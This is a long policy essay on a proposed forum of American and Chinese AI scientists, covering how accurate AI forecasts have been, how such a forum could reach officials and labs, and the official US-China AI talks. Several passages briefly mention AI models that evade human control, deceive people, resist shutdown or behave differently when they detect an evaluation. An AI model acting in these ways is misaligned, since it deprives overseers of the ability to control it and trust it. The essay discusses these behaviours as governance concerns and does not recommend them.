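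The cybersecurity agency heads of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave a similar warning on June 22. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense, writing, "The timeline is not years, it is months." NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) also warns that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors, but it doesn't predict that unskilled people will gain the abilities of states.

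The agencies' warning lends some support to the London forecast, since the agencies can see classified evidence that the scientists can't. But they wanted executives to improve their defenses, which gave them a reason to sound urgent. The agencies and the scientists may also have been reacting to the same new models.

Most evidence since then is about what AI can do. In July the computer scientist Dawn Song commented on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies. She wrote that in two sets of tests, frontier AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. That supports the scientists' premise, but it doesn't show that unskilled attackers have such agents. Companies can restrict access to closed models, so the forecast may depend on how soon an open-weight model is equally capable.

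The forecast covers the year to April 2027, so nobody can score it yet. The signatories could still make it testable by agreeing now on a list of abilities, a definition of an unskilled actor, and a few judges from both countries. They would have to agree before looking for cases, or they would be tempted to choose whichever definition made them right.

### How good AI forecasts have been

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had known answers when the organizers scored them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual results on four AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical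 Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Their Brier score on that question would be about 0.95, almost the worst possible.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress too. In the same tournament, they were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the average individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the average individual, but it did not clearly beat that rule.

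A later group of 421 people did better when they forecast AI progress for 2025 in an AI Digest survey, run at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that they were almost exactly right about two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the best system scored 82%. Some had assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing alarming results. That error is a reason to take the London forecast seriously.

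In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94% by September that year.

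Todd's most striking example is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30%. If the September solution holds up, the first group's Brier score will be 0.04 and the second group's will be 0.49.

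| Who forecast | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | Happened |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | Happened |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
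| AI Digest survey | Americans who call technology the country's top problem, 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Todd, August 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two members of the team behind it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to roughly 75% in July 2026. The scenario was still more accurate than most forecasts of the time. Todd adds that he and most other forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment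 or economic growth by now.

Pooling the two panels' forecasts by averaging them helps when one panel is too high and the other too low, but if American and Chinese academics both underestimate AI, the average will also be too low. The forum should therefore compare its forecasts with a simple trend line and ask anyone whose forecast departs from it to explain why.

Overconfidence is another common fault. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure were right, and let them go as wide as "between 0 and 100%". In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, he found that on a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever happened. Members could do a few practice rounds on questions with known answers before the forum starts scoring their forecasts.

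A member who forecasts accurately for several years will have earned some trust in their short-term forecasts, but may not be a better judge of the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

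### Who expects advanced AI sooner?

Surveys differ on whether Chinese or American researchers expect advanced AI sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 2016 survey in which the median forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was 28 years away among researchers from China and 76 years away among those from the United States. The survey classified respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved to other continents.

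A 2019 survey found a difference in the same direction between researchers educated in Asia and those educated in North America. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when the analysis also included the wording of the question and how good or bad respondents thought such machines would be, only the wording was a significant predictor. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others did, while the wording alone made a 17-year difference.

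*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), a survey conducted in China, found by contrast that most participants did not expect "strong AI" within ten years, and that more thought it would probably come after 2050 than before. It reports that these dates are later than those in surveys elsewhere. The participants included humanities scholars, but the AI professionals among them were, if anything, more inclined to expect a long wait.

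Interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also suggest that Chinese researchers are skeptical, at least about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. A professor from China says that when he raises the idea on the social network Weibo, people don't think it is possible. He adds that they "just want to use AI to make some money". Several European researchers were skeptical too, so researchers in Silicon Valley may be the unusual ones. The interviewers chose a small, deliberately varied sample and don't claim to have found a consensus.

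These results may all be correct. Someone who studied in Beijing and now publishes at the leading international conferences is not typical of people who work on AI in China, and "strong AI" is not the same as high-level machine intelligence. Researchers may also disagree about how general AI will be reached. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* reports that some of China's top scientists doubt that language models will lead to general AI, and that China also funds alternatives, including brain-inspired ones. A scientist with that view could expect little from the next chatbot and still think general AI is close.

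An American official cannot tell from this evidence whether Chinese scientists expect powerful AI sooner than Americans do. A panel from each country answering the same questions on the same day would give a better answer, even with only ten people on each panel.

### Five questions for 2027

The best questions have a clear answer within a year, rely on public information, and concern something one country misjudges about the other. One way to find them is to start with scenarios. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, a forecasting project at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, began with three scenarios for AI and US-China technology tensions, ranging from a calmer relationship to a breakdown of globalization. Forum members could do the same, then ask about small events that would be more likely in one scenario than in the others.

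| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Will an AI system complete software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2027? | Published measurements by METR, an American group that tests AI |
| Will a Chinese company's model beat every OpenAI and Anthropic model at any time in 2027? | A public ranking that both panels choose beforehand |
| Will an unskilled group use AI to shut down a hospital, power or water system in 2027? | A published finding by a national cybersecurity agency, which two judges from each country accept |
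| Will at least one American and one Chinese developer each report that a model evaded human control in real use during 2027? | The developers' own reports |
| Will the Chinese government publicly delay a model's release in 2027 because of cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks? | An official announcement |

The first question is about the pace of progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median forecast as 3.4 hours. On May 8, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Todd's year-end forecast is about 6 hours. If that is right, reaching 24 hours by the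 end of 2027 would take two more doublings.

The two sides could start from a public forecast on the question about Chinese companies. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. A 20% chance spread evenly over four years is about 5% a year. If the American panel gave a much higher number, its members would have to explain what they knew that Lin didn't.

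The cyberattack question is a strict version of the London forecast. For the question about models evading control, incidents have to happen and developers have to admit them, so members who give a low probability should say which of the two they doubt. The last question is whether Beijing will hold back a Chinese model, as Washington has already done with American ones. Many Americans assume it never would. If a Chinese panel gave this a 30% chance, those Americans would learn something useful, and within a year they would have some evidence of whether to believe the forecast.

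None of the five is about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 if it arrives this century, and the forum could not score a forecast like that for decades. Officials may not want one either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of about 80 people, including two members of Congress, at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants noted that such forecasts had often been wrong, though the predicted wait had steadily shortened. They preferred to watch for specific AI abilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods.

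### Honesty, ignorance and the race

Members might distort their forecasts for political effect. A Chinese scientist might play down her country's progress to discourage new export controls, and an American might exaggerate it to win funding. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes this slightly. If a member believes an event has a 40% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If she says 10%, it rises to 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33. She always does best on average by reporting what she believes, an incentive that unscored statements don't provide.

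The prospect of a bad score will not deter a government from dictating its delegation's forecasts. Sealing forecasts until their deadlines pass helps more, because a forecast has little political use while outsiders can't read it. The secretariat can also look for members who are accurate on routine questions but always wrong in the same direction on sensitive ones, though it would need years of data to tell dishonesty from honest bias. These safeguards don't work for forecasts about distant dates, so members should treat those as opinions.

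Academics may also not know what the labs have built. In the Mythos case, for example, the panel's experts were forecasting from a record that an existing model had already doubled. Inviting lab scientists to forecast would help, but a sudden jump in one guest's number could reveal an unreleased model, a risk that doesn't arise with academics who don't know about it. It is safer to ask what the public will know by a certain date, to revise forecasts every six months, and to take trends seriously.

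AI forecasters could provide a third opinion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional human forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, so the forum would need to choose its bots carefully. It should probably use one American system and one Chinese one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that their skill is still uncertain on conditional ones, such as what China would do if the United States slowed down.

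If the forum only wanted accurate predictions, it might therefore do better to get them from a bot. But an American can't learn from a bot's forecast what Chinese scientists believe or why. A badly mistaken forecast can be the most useful one to hear, because people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

The most serious worry is that short timelines would feed a race. If both panels announced that decisive AI systems were two years away, some officials would conclude that their country had to build them first. *Pacing the Frontier* is evidence that people can draw the opposite conclusion. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, citing a real risk that AI would soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately slow frontier AI development. But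 they also said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so a short timeline with no prospect of coordination could still intensify the race.

Company leaders already tell officials constantly that AI is moving fast. The forum could add what the other country's scientists expect to go wrong, and whether they think their own government would hold back. Publishing forecasts of danger alongside forecasts of capability would make it harder to quote only the capability forecasts. If members still think a question is too provocative to publish, they should seal it before anyone answers. If they wait until they have seen the numbers, they will be tempted to hide any that embarrass them.

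## Why might the forum's influence stay within universities?

The main objection to a forum of academics is that its members would learn a lot from each other but nobody with power would hear about it. It rests on four claims: academics don't know what the frontier labs know, they can't reach decision-makers, contact with a rival country makes officials at home trust them less, and security agencies and labs prefer their own sources. All four are largely true in Washington but much less so in Beijing, where some of the leading AI professors advise the government or help run companies.

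### What the labs know

Academics lack much of the decisive knowledge because they usually can't examine a model before its release. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) calls frontier developers the world's foremost experts on their own products and wants the US government to work closely with them in its talks with China.

Recent events support him. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the official AI talks that had begun in 2024. They "didn't seem particularly interested", he recalls in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries. By then AI safety had been missing from the public US-China agenda for two years, according to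 Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* Mythos apparently did more to restart the talks than Sullivan's advice or the unofficial dialogues that had continued in the meantime, though the dialogues may have given officials ideas to use once they were alarmed.

But the people who know most about the models also have a commercial interest in them. In September 2026 American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow frontier development, and NPR reported that this "did not go over well in China". A Chinese official could easily suspect the companies of wanting to slow development while they were ahead. Academics with no stake in those companies would know less about the models but might be easier to believe.

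The labs also have no special insight into what Chinese scientists expect from AI, or why. The forum's members would be the experts on that subject. The objection is therefore much stronger against a forum that tells officials what AI can do than against one that tells them what the other country's scientists think.

### What contact costs at home

Talking to Chinese scientists can be a liability in the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that American policymakers worry about technical cooperation improving China's military capabilities, and that legislators have proposed restricting joint AI research. Ryan Hass told Brookings that he heard doubts about unofficial dialogues both during and after his time in government. A professor who depends on federal grants has more to lose from such suspicion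 than a retired general does.

In China, foreign contacts seem to have raised some scientists' standing. Singer and colleagues argue that Chinese experts helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy by attending the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and signing international statements. They could then offer to represent China abroad, which the government wanted. This doesn't mean the government also wanted their advice on restraining Chinese companies.

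An idea that sounds American may also do badly in Beijing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports. A Chinese member of the forum would therefore have good reason to present what she learned there as a Chinese idea. This might be the best way to get it adopted, but it would also hide the forum's role.

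### The White House and US security agencies

US officials mostly hear about unofficial dialogues from former officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who first led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, belongs to the group that met in Thailand in May 2024. Another participant said that former officials like the two of them could talk to old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer", according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The American team also met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. These are good ways to reach the government, but most computer science professors don't have former colleagues at the Pentagon.

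Sarah Beran's testimony is more valuable because she saw Track II dialogues from inside government. She was the senior China official on Biden's National Security Council when Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. She told NPR that the White House floated ideas in Track II dialogues about how the talks might resume, then took them back into official channels. The two presidents agreed to restore the talks in 2023. Beran will soon lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs such dialogues, so she is not a neutral witness. Her example also concerns ideas that began in the White House. It shows that officials will use a dialogue to test their own ideas, much as Soviet officials may have used Pugwash to test the black-box idea, but not that they will listen to ideas the participants bring.

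R. David Edelman, who has also worked in the White House, thinks they sometimes do. He told Brookings that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies and hope outside experts will supply more creative ideas. But he conceded that Track II can never have more access than Track I.

Security agencies are likely to be the most skeptical audience. An intelligence analyst can compare an intercepted message with other evidence, but a professor's account of a conversation in Singapore depends on the word of a foreigner, who may have tailored his remarks for the analyst. Summaries then further weaken the account as evidence, as in the Bayesian example, where an official heard about a real delay and still had reason to race.

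An administration can also lose interest. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in an economic dialogue that covers AI, told NPR that unofficial talks need some support from both governments. He said the talks can "buy time" but can't make up for a lack of leadership.

### American labs

An American lab could act on a forum's idea without waiting for the government. Lab employees, including an Anthropic researcher who signed the IDAIS statement in Venice, have attended meetings with Chinese scientists. The labs also hire from the universities where the forum's American members would teach. So academics can reach people inside the labs quite easily, but an engineer who likes an idea may have no say over when the company releases a model.

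There is less evidence that any of these contacts has changed a lab's behavior. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks gave results similar to his company's. Chinese safety research had evidently reached a leader of a frontier lab. But the Shanghai laboratory had built and run its own tests, and Clark could compare the results without attending a forum.

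A forum might be more useful to the labs as a source on how Chinese developers work. American companies often justify speed by pointing to China, and *Pacing the Frontier*, which lab employees signed, describes the pressure not to slow down alone. If Chinese members reported that developers in their country hold back models that fail a dangerous-capability test, those employees would have a better argument inside their own companies. They would need verifiable evidence, because a manager who wants to release a model has good reason to doubt a second-hand reassurance.

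### The Chinese leadership and ministries

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best-documented example of scientists bringing ideas about AI risk to the Chinese state. Its founders call it China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023. Singer, Elmgren and Guest reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

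The people who built it were already well connected. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. Xi Jinping has praised Andrew Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Fu Ying had been a vice foreign minister. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy.

They were also lucky with timing. In June 2024, Max Tegmark's comments at a conference in Beijing prompted several Chinese panelists to speak warmly of a Chinese safety institute. In July, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some set up websites that claimed the title. That September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a national network. The association appeared in Paris in February 2025 as a coalition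 of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between the competing groups.

Scientists met foreign colleagues, took up the idea of an institution, and won government support for a Chinese version. This is very close to what advocates of a forum hope for. But two governments had already created such an institution, which gave Beijing a diplomatic reason to want one too. A forum's proposals would usually lack that advantage.

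The association was also much weaker than the institutes it was modeled on. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no sign that it had its own staff or budget. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees, and it tested companies' models, which the Chinese association did not do. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts "development" first.

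Chinese leaders have since spoken more directly about the dangers. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, held only its second study session on AI and called for systems to monitor risks, give warning and respond to emergencies. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for AI to remain "always under human control". In September the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI described models that deceive people or resist shutdown. MIRI, an American nonprofit that campaigns for international limits on AI, collected these statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, and it chose encouraging examples.

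The scientists may well have contributed. Xue's committee used the phrase "always under human control" in 2021, at least in English translation, five years before Xi did. But this is evidence that a Chinese adviser influenced his own government, and the phrase is two years older than IDAIS. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations was already asking for people to retain the ability to press a "stop button". The standards body drew on reports from industry when it wrote about models resisting shutdown.

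Participants in the IDAIS meeting of March 2024 also met senior Chinese officials in Beijing, four months before the party's call for AI safety supervision. The party's official explanation of that goal mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms rather than loss of control, so the meeting may not have influenced it. Officials also have other reasons to meet foreign scientists, including courtesy, curiosity and the wish to keep an eye on them. The meeting is good evidence that IDAIS has access in Beijing, but showing influence would require a decision that officials made differently afterwards.

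Chinese security analysts do read some of the same science. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security, cited the International AI Safety Report and Mythos in arguing that China and the United States should cooperate on AI risks. Its analysts could have learned about both by reading, so the citations don't show that a meeting influenced them.

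### The Chinese military

The Chinese military is the hardest audience to reach and to observe. The dialogue that met in Thailand has tried to reach it through exercises about accidents. In one, an AI-enabled weapon hits a plane belonging to "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" and kills the pilot. The country responsible blames an algorithmic error. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this explanation unless the country had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had arrived wanting to discuss general principles.

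The same official recalled a Chinese official proposing a 75% safety level for weapons. When the Americans objected, the Chinese official asked, possibly as a joke, whether that would mean one dead American. Participants can learn something from an exercise without finding out what the army will do.

The official also assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that an intelligence report would get it to Beijing faster. Such a report could also be the quickest way to reach Chinese commanders. But a commander who reads that Americans are worried about unreliable weapons may conclude that the Americans want to slow China down.

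Shanahan credits unofficial dialogue with one success in military AI, the presidents' statement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He told NPR that the statement was possible only because of "years of quiet dialogue". The timing fits, since the experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua group had agreed on the principle by April 2024. But *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the official talks of May 2024 with the same result, and both could have helped. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls the statement the presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security, but grants that it may sound easy to agree on. If neither military had planned to let a machine make that decision, the statement reassured people without changing anyone's plans.

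### Chinese labs

Professors in China are often closer to AI companies than American professors are. Tang Jie, for example, is a professor at Tsinghua and the chief scientist of Zhipu. If he heard a good idea at a forum meeting about how to test models, he could raise it at the company himself. Yao's undergraduate program at Tsinghua has also trained many of the people who run Chinese start-ups. In the United States, companies do most frontier research, and a professor who takes a senior post at a lab can usually no longer take part as an independent academic.

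Companies build most of China's best models too, so the difference is easy to exaggerate. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Chinese leaders evidently want to hear from people who build successful models, just as American leaders do. The heads of Chinese AI companies have also said less about catastrophic risk than the professors have. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy knew of fewer expressions of concern from them, although a few had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing.

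Some safety practices have nevertheless spread to Chinese labs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to set risk thresholds at which they would take protective measures. Zhipu signed at the time, and two more Chinese companies signed in early 2025. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry also wrote a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The promises are voluntary, but the domestic version brought a foreign idea to far more Chinese companies than the original had.

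The association's history also suggests that national interests may limit which ideas spread. Yoshua Bengio has argued that publishing the weights of ever more powerful models could be catastrophic. Fu Ying had signed two IDAIS statements alongside him, but she challenged this view when she announced the association in 2025. She wrote that open models may be easier to misuse, but that they also make problems easier to find. Her argument is respectable, but it also suits Chinese companies, many of which publish their models. Singer and colleagues conclude that technical ideas about safety can cross borders when they complement national interests, which would leave a forum with little to offer where the two conflict.

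### Did unofficial talks put AI on the agenda in 2023?

On November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to establish official talks on AI, according to the state media report *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (Xinhua, 2023). A participant in the Thailand dialogue told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among their summit's seven results without Track II. The participant said the subject was so complicated that someone had to make officials on both sides comfortable recommending it to their leaders.

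This account of how a subject gets onto an agenda is believable, but it comes from an anonymous person who has put years into such dialogues. The organizers of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue could claim some of the same credit, but in April 2024 Brookings said only that the two teams had worked discreetly, partly to "help lay a path" for the governments to deal with each other directly.

AI might easily have reached the summit's agenda anyway. China published its own initiative on global AI governance in October 2023, and both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration about two weeks before the summit. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) traces the presidents' commitment to months of preparation by Chinese and American representatives.

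How much credit Track II deserves depends on how likely AI was to make the agenda without it. Suppose AI had an 85% chance with the unofficial dialogues and a 70% chance without them. Given that AI did make the agenda, the probability that the dialogues made the difference is (0.85 − 0.70)/0.85, or about 18%. If the chance without them was only 30%, that probability is about 65%. The anonymous participant must have had something like the second case in mind, but the first seems closer to the truth, since AI was in the news all year and both governments were already signing declarations about it.

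The dialogues also did not prepare the governments very well for official talks. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the agreement modest and noted that the White House spoke of AI safety, while the Chinese text only listed AI with subjects such as counter-narcotics. When the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese had brought diplomats who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic". He and his colleagues had been talking to Chinese experts for five years by then, so either they had not learned what Beijing wanted from official talks or the people preparing the meeting had not asked them.

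Even if Track II deserves most of the credit for 2023, the evidence would favor a different kind of forum, because former officials and security experts dominated those dialogues, as Xu and Sun complained in 2024. Their success would show that former officials can carry ideas to their successors, but it would be much weaker evidence that computer scientists can influence officials.

### When physicists advised presidents

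Scientists at the early Pugwash conferences had advantages that AI researchers lack. President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in late 1957, a few months after the first conference and just after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Many of its members were university physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb or radar during the war. Jerome Wiesner was a member and also went to Pugwash meetings. As Kennedy's science adviser from 1961, he could take a Soviet scientist's argument directly to the president.

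The government also owned the most important knowledge. It paid for the weapons laboratories, and the University of California ran two of them. A physicist with a security clearance could study secret test results, return to teaching, and talk to Soviet colleagues with a good idea of which questions mattered. The modern equivalent would be a professor who had seen an unreleased model's test results and could take her concerns to the president. Few American academics are in that position, because companies own the models.

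Even then, access did not settle arguments. Edward Teller of the Livermore laboratory, whose credentials were as good as those of the scientists who wanted a test ban, campaigned against it. The access also ended in 1973, when Richard Nixon abolished the committee after some of its members had opposed his policies.

In this respect China today is more like the United States in 1960. Xue and Zeng have official advisory roles, and Yao is famous enough to get attention. An American member could reasonably hope that what she told them would reach a ministry, but they would have much less reason to expect that what they told her would reach the US government.

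### Remedies and what they cost

Most ways of improving the forum's access would make it somewhat less candid or independent. Making lab scientists full members would connect the forum directly to the companies, but it could no longer claim to be disinterested, and Chinese members might take whatever a lab employee said as company policy. Guests who attend single sessions affect candor and independence less, but they also have less reason to argue for the forum's ideas when they get home.

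Former officials have the best record of getting ideas heard in Washington, but their access doesn't last. A Biden appointee who could talk informally with friends in government in 2024 would have found many of them out of office a year later, so the forum would need people from both parties. Former officials also tend to steer a conversation towards security and negotiation. If two or three of them attended only the last day of a meeting, they could learn enough to pass on its ideas without taking over the discussion.

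Regular briefings in both capitals would be cheap. Chinese members will probably have to report to someone anyway, so the main effect would be to give Washington similar information. But a scientist who knows that the Pentagon will hear her remarks within a month is likely to be less candid, even if her name isn't attached to them. Briefing both governments from the same text would help a little, because members could check it beforehand and officials in each country would know what the other had heard.

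The best route for scientists is probably through the bodies that test AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, deals with the labs as part of its job, and its technical staff could use a better test without waiting for a change of policy. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry do similar work. Singer suggests discussing how to organize "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave before its public release. China Daily reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has proposed exchanges on testing models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

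These bodies depend on political favor too. The first director of the American institute resigned shortly after the change of administration. The US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which also tests models, on its list of restricted organizations. Kyle Chan of Brookings stresses that engagement on AI needs a "green light from the top in China", which Chinese testers would presumably want before they joined anything. If serving officials attended, the forum would become a Track 1.5 dialogue, and either government could stop it by keeping its officials at home. Members could avoid this by publishing a test and letting the testing bodies adopt it.

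Combining several routes to officials helps less when they all depend on officials being receptive. Suppose the forum has three routes, each with a 20% chance of getting an idea adopted. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Suppose instead that officials are receptive only half the time, and that each route works 40% of the time when they are and never when they aren't. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 39%. Adding more routes could never raise it above 50%. To do better, the forum would have to last until officials became receptive.

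### What influence would look like

Attendance, praise and similar language are the easiest signs of influence to collect, but they are weak. It is a stronger sign when someone spends time or money, or gives up some freedom of action.

| Audience | Weak sign | Stronger sign |
|---|---|---|
| White House and US security agencies | Officials attend a briefing | Officials ask the forum to study a question, then use the answer in a policy document |
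| American labs | An employee signs a statement | A lab adopts a test that the forum designed |
| Chinese leadership and ministries | A speech mentions loss of control | A ministry pays for testing or issues a binding rule based on the forum's work |
| Chinese military | Officers attend a meeting | The military publishes rules on human control of AI-enabled weapons |
| Chinese labs | A company signs voluntary commitments | A company delays a model because it failed a test |

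Even the stronger signs could have other causes. To check, the members could write down ten modest proposals each year, include five chosen at random in their briefings, and hold back the other five for a year. After three years they would have 15 proposals of each kind. If officials had adopted four of the briefed proposals and one of those held back, that would be encouraging, but chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable about 16% of the time.

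The experiment would work only for proposals that can safely wait, and probably only in Washington, because Chinese members who have to report on each meeting could hardly promise to leave half the ideas out of their reports.

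## What could scientists add to the official US-China AI talks?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but they have not said publicly which incidents would justify an alert. Scientists could help decide which ones should, and they could probably keep meeting during some of the disputes that stop official talks. However, they can't make either government send or answer a warning.

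### Geneva and the two years after it

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the US delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

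China sent agencies that deal with AI to the meeting but put diplomats in charge of them. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator among the participants. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* therefore simplifies slightly when it calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats.

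The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing wanted the talks to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. Diplomats were a sensible choice for the first purpose and specialists for the second. Accounts of the meeting's subject also differ, with Brookings saying it focused on military uses of AI and the White House describing it as a discussion of AI risk and safety.

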